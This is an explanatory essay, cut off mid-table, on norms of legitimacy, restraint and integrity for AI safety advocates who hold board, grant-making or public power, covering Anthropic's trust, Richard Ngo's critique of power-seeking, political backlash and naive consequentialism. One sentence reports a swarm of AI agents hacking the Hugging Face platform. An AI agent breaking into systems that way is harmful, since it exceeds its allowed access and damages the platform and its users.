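# Norms of legitimacy and self-restraint for AI safety advocates who hold institutional power

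## Who the advocates are and what counts as a norm of conduct

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that work, inside or outside AI companies and governments, to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One of the earliest, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and an online community grew up around him, as The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, recounts. Some advocates now choose company directors, award grants worth tens of millions of dollars or run one of the most valuable companies in the world.

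People in such positions face questions that a blogger seldom does, such as whether a grant-maker should disclose that a relative works for a company her grantees evaluate, or whether directors may remove a chief executive they no longer trust without warning anyone. Allies and critics have proposed norms for such cases. They pushed harder for these norms in response to the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was effective altruism's most famous donor, and the OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

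### A movement, a funder and a company

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, was an early source of money and staff for AI safety. Its ideas go back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. The movement took shape around groups such as GiveWell, which has rated charities since 2007, and Giving What We Can, where since 2009 members have pledged to donate at least 10% of their income.

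Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that it gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

Anthropic makes the Claude AI models. Seven people founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh a wider public good alongside the interests of investors.

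The three overlap. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and a leading proponent of EA, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. But the overlap does not make them one organisation with one view. EA has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) explains. Robinson, the centre's head, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety". Funding figures partly support this claim. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its 2026 commitment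 to GiveWell's global health recommendations at $1 billion, half of that amount.

Many advocates have no particular tie to EA. A notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from September 2026, lists a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is founding a safety institute, a coalition of worried staff from several AI companies, an attempt to organise a safety-minded labour union, and PauseAI, a protest movement whose global and American branches had just fallen out.

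Others carry the label reluctantly or against their will. Dario Amodei says that he is not part of EA, but his name is number 43 on the register of Giving What We Can, which he signed in 2010 as an unknown graduate student, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A person can keep a pledge and still leave the movement that invented it. Berger told Smith that the label "definitely has a lot of baggage", that the goal behind it still resonates with him, and that his organisation pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by Trump administration officials, begun in 2026, to use the name as a term of abuse, which gives people another reason to avoid it. A person's role is a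 better guide than the label for questions of conduct.

### The power they hold

Control over a company's board is the most formal kind of power, and a person can hold it without sitting on the board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect a majority of the directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It has used this power, for example, to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and can act only through their choice of directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks to him like a body for good governance,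 not for AI safety.

Grant-makers help decide which organisations exist. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a group it had helped to start. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face the following July, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger thinks infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". A funder's decision years earlier therefore helped determine who was available to investigate.

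The United States, Britain and several other countries now have AI safety institutes, where officials work on the risks of advanced models. Berger observed that these institutes have struggled to retain staff, and he expects that regulators may later hire people who built their expertise with philanthropic funding. Such hiring would extend the grant-maker's influence into government as well.

Other advocates work at AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his move from Open Philanthropy, where he had led a team that studied the stakes of transformative AI, to a job helping to design Claude's character and the written constitution behind it. Few people had a vote on his appointment, yet his work may affect how a very widely used system behaves.

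People can have public authority, the power to be believed, without being appointed to a position. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in September 2026, but about six came through the conference room to ask him what they should do. Mowshowitz relays the story from New York magazine's Intelligencer in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and adds that Soares and Yudkowsky's book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar.

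People lose these kinds of power in different ways. A director can lose a vote, a grant-maker can lose a donor, and an official or an engineer can lose their job. No procedure exists for removing Soares from his position in that conference room, but he loses it when the members of Congress stop listening to him.

### Legality and two kinds of legitimacy

Arguments about whether an advocate used power properly often confuse legality, procedural legitimacy and perceived legitimacy. Legality, the simplest, is whether the decision complied with the law and the organisation's own binding documents. A decision has procedural legitimacy when the people entitled to make it did so fairly. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which those affected accept a decision or an authority as rightful.

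An invented case shows how legal rules and norms of conduct can differ. A charity owns an AI company and has five directors. Its bylaws let any three of them remove a colleague at a meeting, with or without a reason, if they give two days' notice. Local law requires nothing more. Three directors suspect a fourth, Ruth, of passing a confidential safety report to a newspaper. They give notice of a meeting without saying what it is about. Ruth is travelling and does not attend. They vote her out and tell her by email the next morning.

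The dismissal is lawful, but it meets only half of what procedural legitimacy requires, because the right people made the decision without hearing from Ruth. She might have shown the directors that someone else leaked the report, or that she leaked it for a reason worth knowing. These facts don't determine the decision's perceived legitimacy, which also depends on what the staff thought of Ruth. They may widely accept the unfair decision if they disliked her, or threaten to resign if they trusted her, as they might have done even after a scrupulous hearing.

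In another version of the case, the directors hear Ruth out, she admits the leak, and everyone, including the staff, agrees that she should go. A lawyer then finds that the notice went out a day late. The decision is fair and accepted, but a court might still set it aside.

Political philosophers and social theorists have studied legitimacy with states in mind. John Rawls, in his "Reply to Habermas" (1995), held that a law can be both legitimate and unjust, since its legitimacy comes from the accepted procedure that produced it, although results that are unjust enough will eventually corrupt that legitimacy. Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), asked why people obey. He treated legitimacy as a belief among the ruled, which might rest on legal rules, tradition or a leader's personal gifts. Rawls's idea is close to procedural legitimacy and Weber's to perceived legitimacy, so both can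 apply to the same board.

Neither account applies neatly to a company or a foundation. An employee can resign, whereas citizens mostly cannot leave their state, so her claim to a say is weaker. But people outside an AI company, who would suffer if its product did serious harm, cannot resign to escape that risk, which leaves open whose acceptance counts. Anthropic concedes part of the difficulty in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It explains that the public benefit form makes it "legally permissible" for directors to balance the public interest against profit, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The trust is meant to fill that gap. Yet Anthropic also states that the existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with the company, so the public on whose behalf they act has no part in the choice. The trustees' independence from investors makes the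 arrangement fairer, but it does not give them a mandate from the public.

Philanthropy has a version of the same problem. Berger told Smith that private giving suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but would never win a majority vote and have no market to serve them. On this view, the lack of majority support is part of the reason to fund them privately. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports the obvious objection, among other criticisms of EA, that a few very rich people then gain outsized influence over how society develops. Berger's argument works best for bed nets, which the people affected would presumably welcome. It is weaker for grants that shape how a government will regulate an industry, because the people affected disagree with one another and have a vote.

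### Laws, rules, social norms and resolutions

A norm of conduct is a standard for how someone in a given role should act, and one that other people can hold them to. Such norms can take several forms, which differ in who can change them and what happens when someone breaks them.

A law binds because a state made it, and courts or regulators can enforce it. Delaware law, for example, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance several interests. An organisation's rule binds people who hold particular roles in it, and the organisation can amend the rule through its own procedure. The trust's right to elect directors began as such a rule, but courts will protect it now that it is part of the company's share structure.

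A social norm exists when the members of a group mostly follow a standard, expect each other to follow it and think worse of those who break it. Nobody has to issue it or write it down. For example, Mowshowitz discusses why current staff of AI companies so rarely speak in public about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity. He thinks the main reason is cultural pressure, which is a social norm, and that staff sometimes also lack permission, which an organisation's rule requires. An outsider who sees only that staff are silent cannot tell which is the cause. A reformer needs to know, because changing the policy will remove the rule but may leave the pressure as it was.

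A personal resolution binds only the person who makes it, and that person can withdraw it. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which WFTV valued at $112 billion at the listing price. According to Dagens PS, the pledges are voluntary and revocable. A resolution becomes more than personal when its maker announces it and invites others to check whether it is kept. The founders have announced their pledges, and reporters will presumably do some of the checking, but nobody can compel the founders to give the money.

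### The adoption ladder

People who discuss these norms tend to treat "many of us believe in this" as if it meant "this is how we operate". A five-stage scale makes this error easier to catch, because each stage requires a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | Evidence that places a norm there | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A dated text that names the conduct and the people who should follow it | A general appeal to behave well |
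| Publicly endorsed | Public support from people or organisations whom the norm would bind | Praise from people whom it would cost nothing |
| Written into rules | A statute, bylaw, contract or policy that binds identifiable people | A list of values |
| Monitored | Someone other than the person bound has access to the facts and reports on compliance | A promise to review oneself |
| Enforced by a sanction | A known case in which someone broke the norm and lost a post, money or standing for it | A power to punish that nobody has used |

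The Centre for Effective Altruism has published guiding principles for the movement and states that practising EA "means acting in accordance with its core principles". Despite its wording, this statement counts as public endorsement, not a rule, unless some organisation makes a job or a grant depend on it. The trust's power over Anthropic's board, by contrast, is in writing, though Mowshowitz reads the company's registration document for the stock market listing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A written rule constrains people less when they can set it aside themselves, so anyone placing a norm at this stage should also ask who can amend it.

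A good example of evidence of monitoring is the review of Anthropic's risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but still affirmed that the risk was low. An outside reviewer who can publish unwelcome findings does something an internal committee may not be able to do. Monitoring and enforcement are separate stages because a reviewer like METR cannot impose a penalty.

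Organizations can also weaken norms they have adopted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on safeguards for more capable models, used to commit the company to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The third version, released in 2026, dropped that commitment. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of complaints against the company, and Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices may well show good faith, but they do not restore the commitment. Mowshowitz interprets the registration document to mean that Anthropic now wants the whole industry to slow down together and will not do so alone. On that reading, Anthropic publicly endorses the norm of slowing down, but only conditionally.

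The stages do not always come in order. A funder can quietly drop a grantee for conduct that no document forbids, so a social norm can carry a sanction without first becoming a written rule. Such cases are hard to count because employers and funders rarely publish their reasons, and a person who leaves under pressure may prefer to call it a career move. The lack of a recorded sanction therefore shows only that none has become public.

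## Why people who want to reduce AI risk might limit their own power

People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe have a reason to gather as much influence as they can, so a norm of restraint needs an argument. Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) offers one. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, posted it on forums where advocates debate one another, and commenters examined almost every step of the argument.

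### The argument

Ngo claims that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control which values AI systems end up with, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, keeping research or models unreleased, and recruiting students. He grants that nobody gets anything done without some of this, but he thinks AI safety advocates do it more than most campaigning groups. They judge actions by results, and power helps with nearly any result. They also believe that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late, and they have concentrated on a fairly uniform elite.

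Ngo then argues that people are wary of anyone who seems to be gaining power, and push back even when the stated reasons are good. He considers this sensible, because a selfish power-seeker would give the same noble reasons as an honest one, so an outsider does better to look at who would end up with more power. His examples of this pushback from before 2024 include public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of decisions to keep AI models closed, and the rise of accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and rallied around open-source models.

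He then argues that the gamble will get bigger. Someone who invests money and effort in AI early may have far more power later if AI becomes as important as she expects. But once others see that control over AI matters, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will compete for it.

Ngo concludes that advocates should put legitimacy first, for example by informing the public or by building mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also concludes that they should care more about whether decision-makers are broadly competent and less about whether those people already worry about AI, since he expects the worry to spread as AI improves. He later warned against believing that it is your job to "ensure" that things go well, which he thought might be the most important practical lesson. A person who believes this will try to control anyone who might spoil her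 plan, and when they resist, she becomes more worried and seeks more control.

Ngo describes a drawback of gaining power that he thinks advocates overlook, but he leaves open the possibility that they should sometimes gain it anyway.

### Whether advocates are unusual

One reader asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one, sought power any less than the AI safety movement. Ngo answered that he had said "most" groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to rank easily. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* uses climate campaigning to argue that people worried about AI should patiently build relationships with those in power, which is power-seeking by Ngo's definition. Nobody in the exchange measured this, so the comparison between movements rests on impressions.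 His argument can hold without the comparison, though. If the world resists people who gather power, advocates will meet resistance even when they are no more ambitious than everyone else.

Another reader doubted that "power-seeking" was a useful term, since hardly anyone would apply it to Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy. Ngo compared this to asking which grain of sand makes a heap. One event is not enough to count as power-seeking, but someone who takes every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find shows a pattern of it.

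Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected to treating advocates as a single group. He said that Lightcone tries to help other people make better decisions and that it could not get money from Open Philanthropy. Ngo agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organisations in the field. But he compared the general complaint to an Episcopalian insisting that he has no real connection with the Baptists, even though the two groups visit each other's churches and support many of the same policies.

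The most awkward comparison was with Ngo's employer, OpenAI, which wanted to build the most powerful technology in history and stood to benefit if advocates lost influence. Ngo added a disclaimer about his job after readers complained that he had left it out. He said he had focused on advocates because everyone already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. One critic replied that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from gaining far more power than any advocate had.

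An author's job can affect which arguments he finds persuasive, though it cannot make his argument false, and Ngo later came close to admitting such an influence. He has since resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold. When the safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, that he was becoming a director there, Ngo commented that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself included, to behave "in low-integrity ways". After leaving OpenAI, Ngo made his argument harsher and directed it at the AI companies too, which counts against the suspicion that it merely served his employer.

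### What provokes the backlash

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the world resists people who seek power. The Gates Foundation seems to be a counterexample, since it has a great deal of money, influences how technology develops and sometimes lobbies governments. This may mean that people object only to some ways of seeking power, but Ngo rejected that idea when a reader suggested it. He thinks you should assume that gaining power will provoke resistance, and distrust the thought that you are clever enough to avoid it. A skilled individual might avoid it, but a movement will find that harder because it has to recruit politically savvy people, who may undermine the culture that made it worth joining.

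Cost is another possible explanation for the backlash against environmentalists. One reader argued that the backlash was inevitable because environmentalists' whole purpose is to make polluters pay for damage, and people dislike new costs. If that is right, even a very humble AI safety movement would meet resistance as soon as it asked for a rule that cost somebody money.

Ngo thought that AI safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI had done perhaps more than anything else to turn accelerationism from some anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. He warned that the result might be a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. A critic answered that accelerationists want the fastest possible progress, so they would have fought anyone who wanted slower progress.

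Leading figures in the Trump administration did begin attacking effective altruism in mid-September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Some of the attacks sound like what Ngo's account would predict. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and a Trump ally, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Both, he wrote, hold that a small group of enlightened people must restrict others for their own good, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, gave a friendlier version of the same explanation in Khaleej Times, saying that effective altruism is now large enough to influence the world and that people have noticed.

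But the cost explanation also fits the reaction. ABC Color reports that Trump and his allies see the warnings as an obstacle to economic growth and the stock market, and their attacks came shortly after Dario Amodei and others in the industry had called for a slower pace. By then, advocates had already been raising money and placing people in institutions for a decade. The timing suggests that a costly demand set off the reaction, although the demand was threatening partly because powerful people were making it.

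Party politics offers another explanation. A reader who later reviewed Ngo's post gave it a score of zero. He did not dispute its facts, but argued that unless the electoral system changes, American politics will polarise any issue that becomes prominent, however its advocates behave. Some of the 2026 campaign looks like an ordinary political effort to pick an opponent. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Critics quoted by Forlini call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

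That concern is a problem for Ngo's claim, because he expected the wider world to push back, not just one political camp. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* cites surveys in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in September 2025. These figures weaken Ngo's claim only a little, because they predate the attacks and measure worry about AI, not trust in those who warn about it.

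Amodei is powerful and also favours costly measures, so the attacks on him cannot show whether power or cost provokes them. Advocates with only one of these properties would provide better evidence. If power provokes the attacks, poor and obscure groups that ask for strict rules should mostly escape them. If the cost of the proposed measures provokes them, rich funders who ask for no rules should escape them.

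### When legitimacy is another route to power

Some readers accepted the danger of a backlash but doubted that legitimacy was the remedy. One argued that if people come to believe whatever an advocate tells them about AI, she has gained power over every decision that depends on AI, however politely she gained it. He thought legitimacy avoids this problem only if it constrains her, for example if people believe her only when she reached her claims by a process with clear limits. Ngo largely agrees. He wrote that prioritising legitimacy means making it harder to get your own ideas implemented when others disagree. An advocate can check whether she is doing this by asking whether anyone can stop her now who could not before. A publicity campaign fails this test if it gives her a larger audience but leaves her with the same freedom.

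Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, applied a similar standard to regulation. He wanted checks and balances that both political sides could trust, closer to those of the United States Constitution, and did not think an agency that approves or vetoes AI models was enough. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recommends a broader movement on more practical grounds, because it may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Earning broad trust and getting what the field wants conflict when the newcomers want something different, and an organiser who would then ignore them wanted them for their numbers.

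One reader raised a different objection to the advice about competence, arguing that some risks may become obvious while others stay hidden, so a leader can look sensible by dealing only with the risks everyone has noticed. A similar reply concluded that success would require people with a rare combination of qualities to hold power. Ngo suspected bias, because mistakes in reasoning about doom tend to make power look necessary. His opponent denied this and said he would want any gain in power to come with constraints on its later use.

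Others feared that cooperation would lead safety advocates to stay silent. One reader saw a fine line between playing nicely and refusing to advocate policies you think would help, because big companies would be uncomfortable with them. Ngo gave this fear some support when he called most proposals for AI safety regulation structurally power-seeking because they would let safety advocates decide which models to allow. He repeated that the label does not make a proposal bad.

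A dispute about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, produced a more useful distinction between seeking power and asking a government to act. MIRI had discussed using a controllable AI to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous one. Someone who plans to do this herself is seeking enormous power. If she asks the United States government to do it, she gains very little, because the government still decides. Ngo doubted that MIRI's good intentions would reassure outsiders, since it is so hard to prove that you want power for the right reasons. But an advocate can practise restraint and still argue openly for a drastic policy, because her audience can reject it.

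### Backlash, fallibility and respect

Ngo's 2024 argument is mainly about what works. Advocates who appeal to legitimacy often have other reasons in mind as well, and it helps to separate them:

- **Backlash:** taking power provokes resistance that may leave you worse off.
- **Fallibility:** you may be wrong about what to do with the power, and having it makes your mistakes larger and harder for others to correct.
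- **Respect:** people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even if you are right and they would never resist.

Two years later, Ngo's argument had shifted towards people's fallibility. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, hoped to advance safety faster than AI's abilities but did the opposite. Several joined a project to let OpenAI's models search the internet because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. That project was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into the AI race.

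He also describes how the reasoning went wrong. Some researchers defended rapid progress by arguing that it would use up the easy advances early and so prevent a sudden jump later. That argument works only if something else, such as a shortage of chips or talent, still holds AI back, but other people in the same community were finding reasons to remove each of those limits too.

Ngo concludes that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals cannot be trusted with great power, and that the alignment community has "lost any moral right" to seek power on altruistic grounds. He does not oppose all power for people who care about alignment, but he objects when they gain it under false pretences or without the integrity to match.

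Much of this history is disputed. Christiano maintains that training on human feedback, a technique he helped develop, was not very important to ChatGPT's success. One commenter on *What Just Happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment*, an earlier part of Ngo's series, suggested that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe. If so, the outcome need not show that anyone chose badly. Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought Ngo had underrated how bad humans in general are at strategy, and gave MIRI's early plans as an example. Dai's point strengthens the case for humility, but it also applies to advocates' rivals, which weakens the case for asking only advocates to be humble.

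A hypothetical case shows how the grounds for restraint differ. Tom drafts technical standards for a government agency. The night before a minister signs a new standard, he could lower a threshold in an annex so that twenty more AI models would need a licence. He is sure this would prevent a disaster. Suppose he is right and nobody would ever find out.

The prospect of a backlash gives Tom no reason to stop. A defender of Ngo's 2024 argument might reply that people who expect to stay undetected are often wrong, but that changes the case, which assumes that Tom will stay undetected.

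Tom's fallibility gives him a reason not to act only if we judge his decision by what he knows. He cannot tell whether he is one of the officials who feel just as sure and are mistaken, and by acting in secret he has shut out anyone who might have corrected him. The more people who could act alone like this, the more likely it is that one of them will do harm, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. That is a good reason to forbid such acts in general. But if we assume that the change really does prevent a disaster, Tom's fallibility is no objection to the result.

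Even then, Tom's act is wrong because it fails to respect the minister. She was entitled to make the decision, and he replaced it with his own while letting her believe it was hers. Preventing a disaster may outweigh this wrong, but anyone who argues that it does has accepted that Tom wronged her.

Christiano has proposed a test that would count against Tom without appealing to anyone's rights. When considering an option, you imagine that choosing it will cause everyone to know you are the kind of person who chooses it. Nobody would trust an official known to alter standards in secret, so by this test Tom should leave the annex alone. Ngo found a gap in the test. If everyone knew that an employee never criticises his company, his silence would mislead nobody, so the test gives him no reason to speak up. In reality people don't know this about him, and they take his silence as a sign that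 the company deserves their trust. The test misses this harm because it assumes that they do know.

These reasons for restraint also call for different remedies. Better public relations might be enough to avoid a backlash. Protecting against error requires someone, such as an outside evaluator, who can find mistakes and get them corrected. Neither remedy gives the affected people a say, which they have only if they or their representatives can refuse what is proposed.

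### If only one side holds back

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, the transcript of a 2024 talk, Ngo suggested that advocates think of themselves as on a team with the rest of humanity. He compared them to first responders, who make a mess if they try to do the whole job. A reader, Noosphere89, disagreed that such a team exists. He replied that human survival might require uncooperative acts, such as restricting open-source AI or centralising its development, and that effective altruists should therefore prepare to win power struggles.

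The strongest objection to restraint is that rivals who accept no limits will take whatever power the scrupulous turn down. If the scrupulous are also the most worried about catastrophe, people who worry less will make the important decisions. *Pragmatisation is the Way Forward* (2026), a reply to Ngo's recent work, adds that norms have little effect on their own, and that even a flawed regulator influences the world more than a blog post with better norms. It proposes dividing the field into intellectual, political and financial arms, with the intellectual arm in charge, but does not explain how that arm would keep control over the other two, which would have the votes and the money.

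Restraint is also hard to reward. Jan Kulveit, a researcher, told Ngo that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their working, but published none of them. He said that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, got his audience by joining OpenAI and then leaving. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for everyone else.

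Defenders of restraint have several answers to the main objection. They argue that advocates would probably lose an open struggle for power, since it would attract people with more talent for it and fewer scruples. They also argue that rivals who seek power suffer for it too. Ngo thinks power-seeking is a big reason why the public distrusts large companies. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that conspicuous spending by the AI industry has led candidates to avoid commenting on AI at all, though a company that wants no new laws might welcome that.

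Ngo's best answer is that the rivals safety advocates feared were often other safety advocates. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each built more powerful models, and the companies most likely to do so in their place also employed people who spoke of safety. He argues that Amodei's push to scale up models at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must win. His critics can accept this history and still think the world is better off with Anthropic. One argued that Anthropic has produced more good alignment research than whichever company would have taken its place, and that it will probably support efforts to pause.

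The objection that rivals may not show the same restraint also has more or less force depending on why someone accepts restraint. If they fear a backlash, the objection is a bet about which strategy works. If they doubt their own judgement, it shows that the alternative may be somebody else's judgement, which lowers the standard theirs has to meet but does not remove the need for outside checks. The objection is weakest if they accept restraint out of respect for the public's right to a say. A rival's ruthlessness may justify some ruthlessness towards that rival, but it does not justify overriding the public, who have done nothing to lose that right.

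Whether advocates can afford to be patient depends largely on how much time they have. Ngo expects them to gain allies as AI improves and more people start to worry, so waiting should help them. Noosphere89 thinks AI might begin to improve itself too fast for institutions to keep up, in which case the allies would arrive too late.

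## Keeping ordinary moral rules when breaking them seems to do more good

The belief that time is short also makes it more tempting to break ordinary moral rules. An advocate who judges acts by their results needs a reason not to lie to a regulator or misuse somebody's money when doing so might help prevent a catastrophe. Several writers in and around effective altruism had offered such reasons well before November 2022, when FTX collapsed and the public learned that the movement's most famous donor had been taking his customers' deposits.

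### Naive and sophisticated consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, adds up everyone's wellbeing and counts each person equally. Naive consequentialism means choosing acts by their directly estimated results, without allowing for one's own errors, indirect harm or the value of keeping rules. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* (2025) repeats the standard example of a doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save two others. A naive consequentialist counts the lives and kills her. Most consequentialists reply that such doctors would destroy people's trust in medicine and so do far more harm than good.

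Sophisticated consequentialists count such side effects. According to the EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, the term can also mean the stronger view that a person should adopt whatever motives will in fact lead her to act well, which may include a plain dislike of lying that involves no thought about results. Consequentialism as a standard for judging acts therefore differs from consequentialism as a way of making decisions. *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things* draws this distinction to free readers from the belief that they must optimise everything all the time.

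The philosopher Richard Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, compares the prudent utilitarian to an archer who aims to one side of the target on a windy day in order to hit it. He borrows from J. L. Mackie a list of reasons to distrust case-by-case calculation: people lack the time and the information, their interests distort their judgement, their will is weak, others will misuse their example, and few can live up to a very demanding morality. Chappell concludes that someone whose rough calculations favour violating another person's rights should assume the calculations are wrong. His prudent utilitarian keeps the rule because she expects to do more good that way in the case in front of her. He distinguishes this from rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would do good if adopted, even where breaking one would do more good.

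*Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* objects to how people use the label. The label is easy to abuse, since anyone can call a calculation naive once it has gone wrong. The idea is useful only if people can use it to identify beforehand which calculations to distrust.

### Warnings before FTX

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, focused on moral calculations that favour the person making them. He argued that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they want power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. Seizing power would therefore seem altruistic to you whether or not it was, so the impression is weak evidence. Yudkowsky called this bias running on corrupted hardware. His remedy was an odd-looking rule that people who care about their group should never cheat their way into power, even for the group's sake. The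 rule has to cover cases where cheating really would help, because biased people will insist that theirs is such a case.

Yudkowsky still regarded this as consequentialism, applied to habits of thought. Since the rule corrects a bias, it would have to change if the bias ran the other way. He imagined creatures who overestimate how much their selfish acts hurt others, and who would stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen. They would need to learn that the ends do not prohibit the means. He also declined to extend the human rule to a society of well-calibrated AIs. He admitted that a human is dodging the question if she refuses to say whether she would kill one person to save five because she could never be certain enough. Every legal system accepts some risk of jailing the innocent, even if nobody states how much.

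Christiano's test, from *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), asks you to imagine that your choice will show everyone what kind of person you are. Your choice can't change what people already thought of you. But Christiano points out that people form their expectations from your record, their experience of similar people, your reputation, and their attempts to read your character and predict your reasoning. All of these reflect, at least a little, how you would really behave. He thinks that together they make it roughly accurate to pretend that your choice settles what others believe.

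Christiano preferred this to firm rules such as "my word is inviolable", because the people he knew who took promises most seriously hardly ever made any, and because someone bound only by the literal content of her word is not much of an ally. His version also has exceptions. For example, he wrote that he would probably lie if declining to answer a question would give a secret away. One reader objected that people trust those who respect the usual notions of integrity, and that a private definition, however elegant, would earn less trust. About six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the post, but he had come to think that his attempts to justify every moral intuition by its results involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".

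Yudkowsky and Christiano were advising individuals, whereas Karnofsky worried about what happens when a whole community adopts the goal of doing the most good. His *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) appeared ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He argued that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing, and that effective altruists cannot define or measure the good they want to maximise. If 80% of the movement's utilitarians decided that their philosophy supports honesty and 20% decided that it does not, he wrote, the result would be an unusually dishonest community, and the 20% might also make honesty less advantageous for everybody else.

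Karnofsky thought that the movement mostly avoided this danger because its members were "reasonable, non-fanatical human beings", who acted with integrity more despite utilitarianism than because of it. One reader thought members already felt pressure to be moderate, since they want to be liked, live normal lives and avoid embarrassing one another. After the collapse, Karnofsky said he would leave most of the essay as it was but make the reassuring part less reassuring.

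### How a small error reverses the verdict

Suppose a deception does 10 units of good for a cause, whether or not anyone discovers it, and does 500 units of harm to the whole community if it is discovered. The true chance of discovery is 5%, but the woman considering the deception puts it at 1%.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost | Average result, with the gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (her estimate) | 5 | gain of 5 |
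| 2% (break-even) | 10 | 0 |
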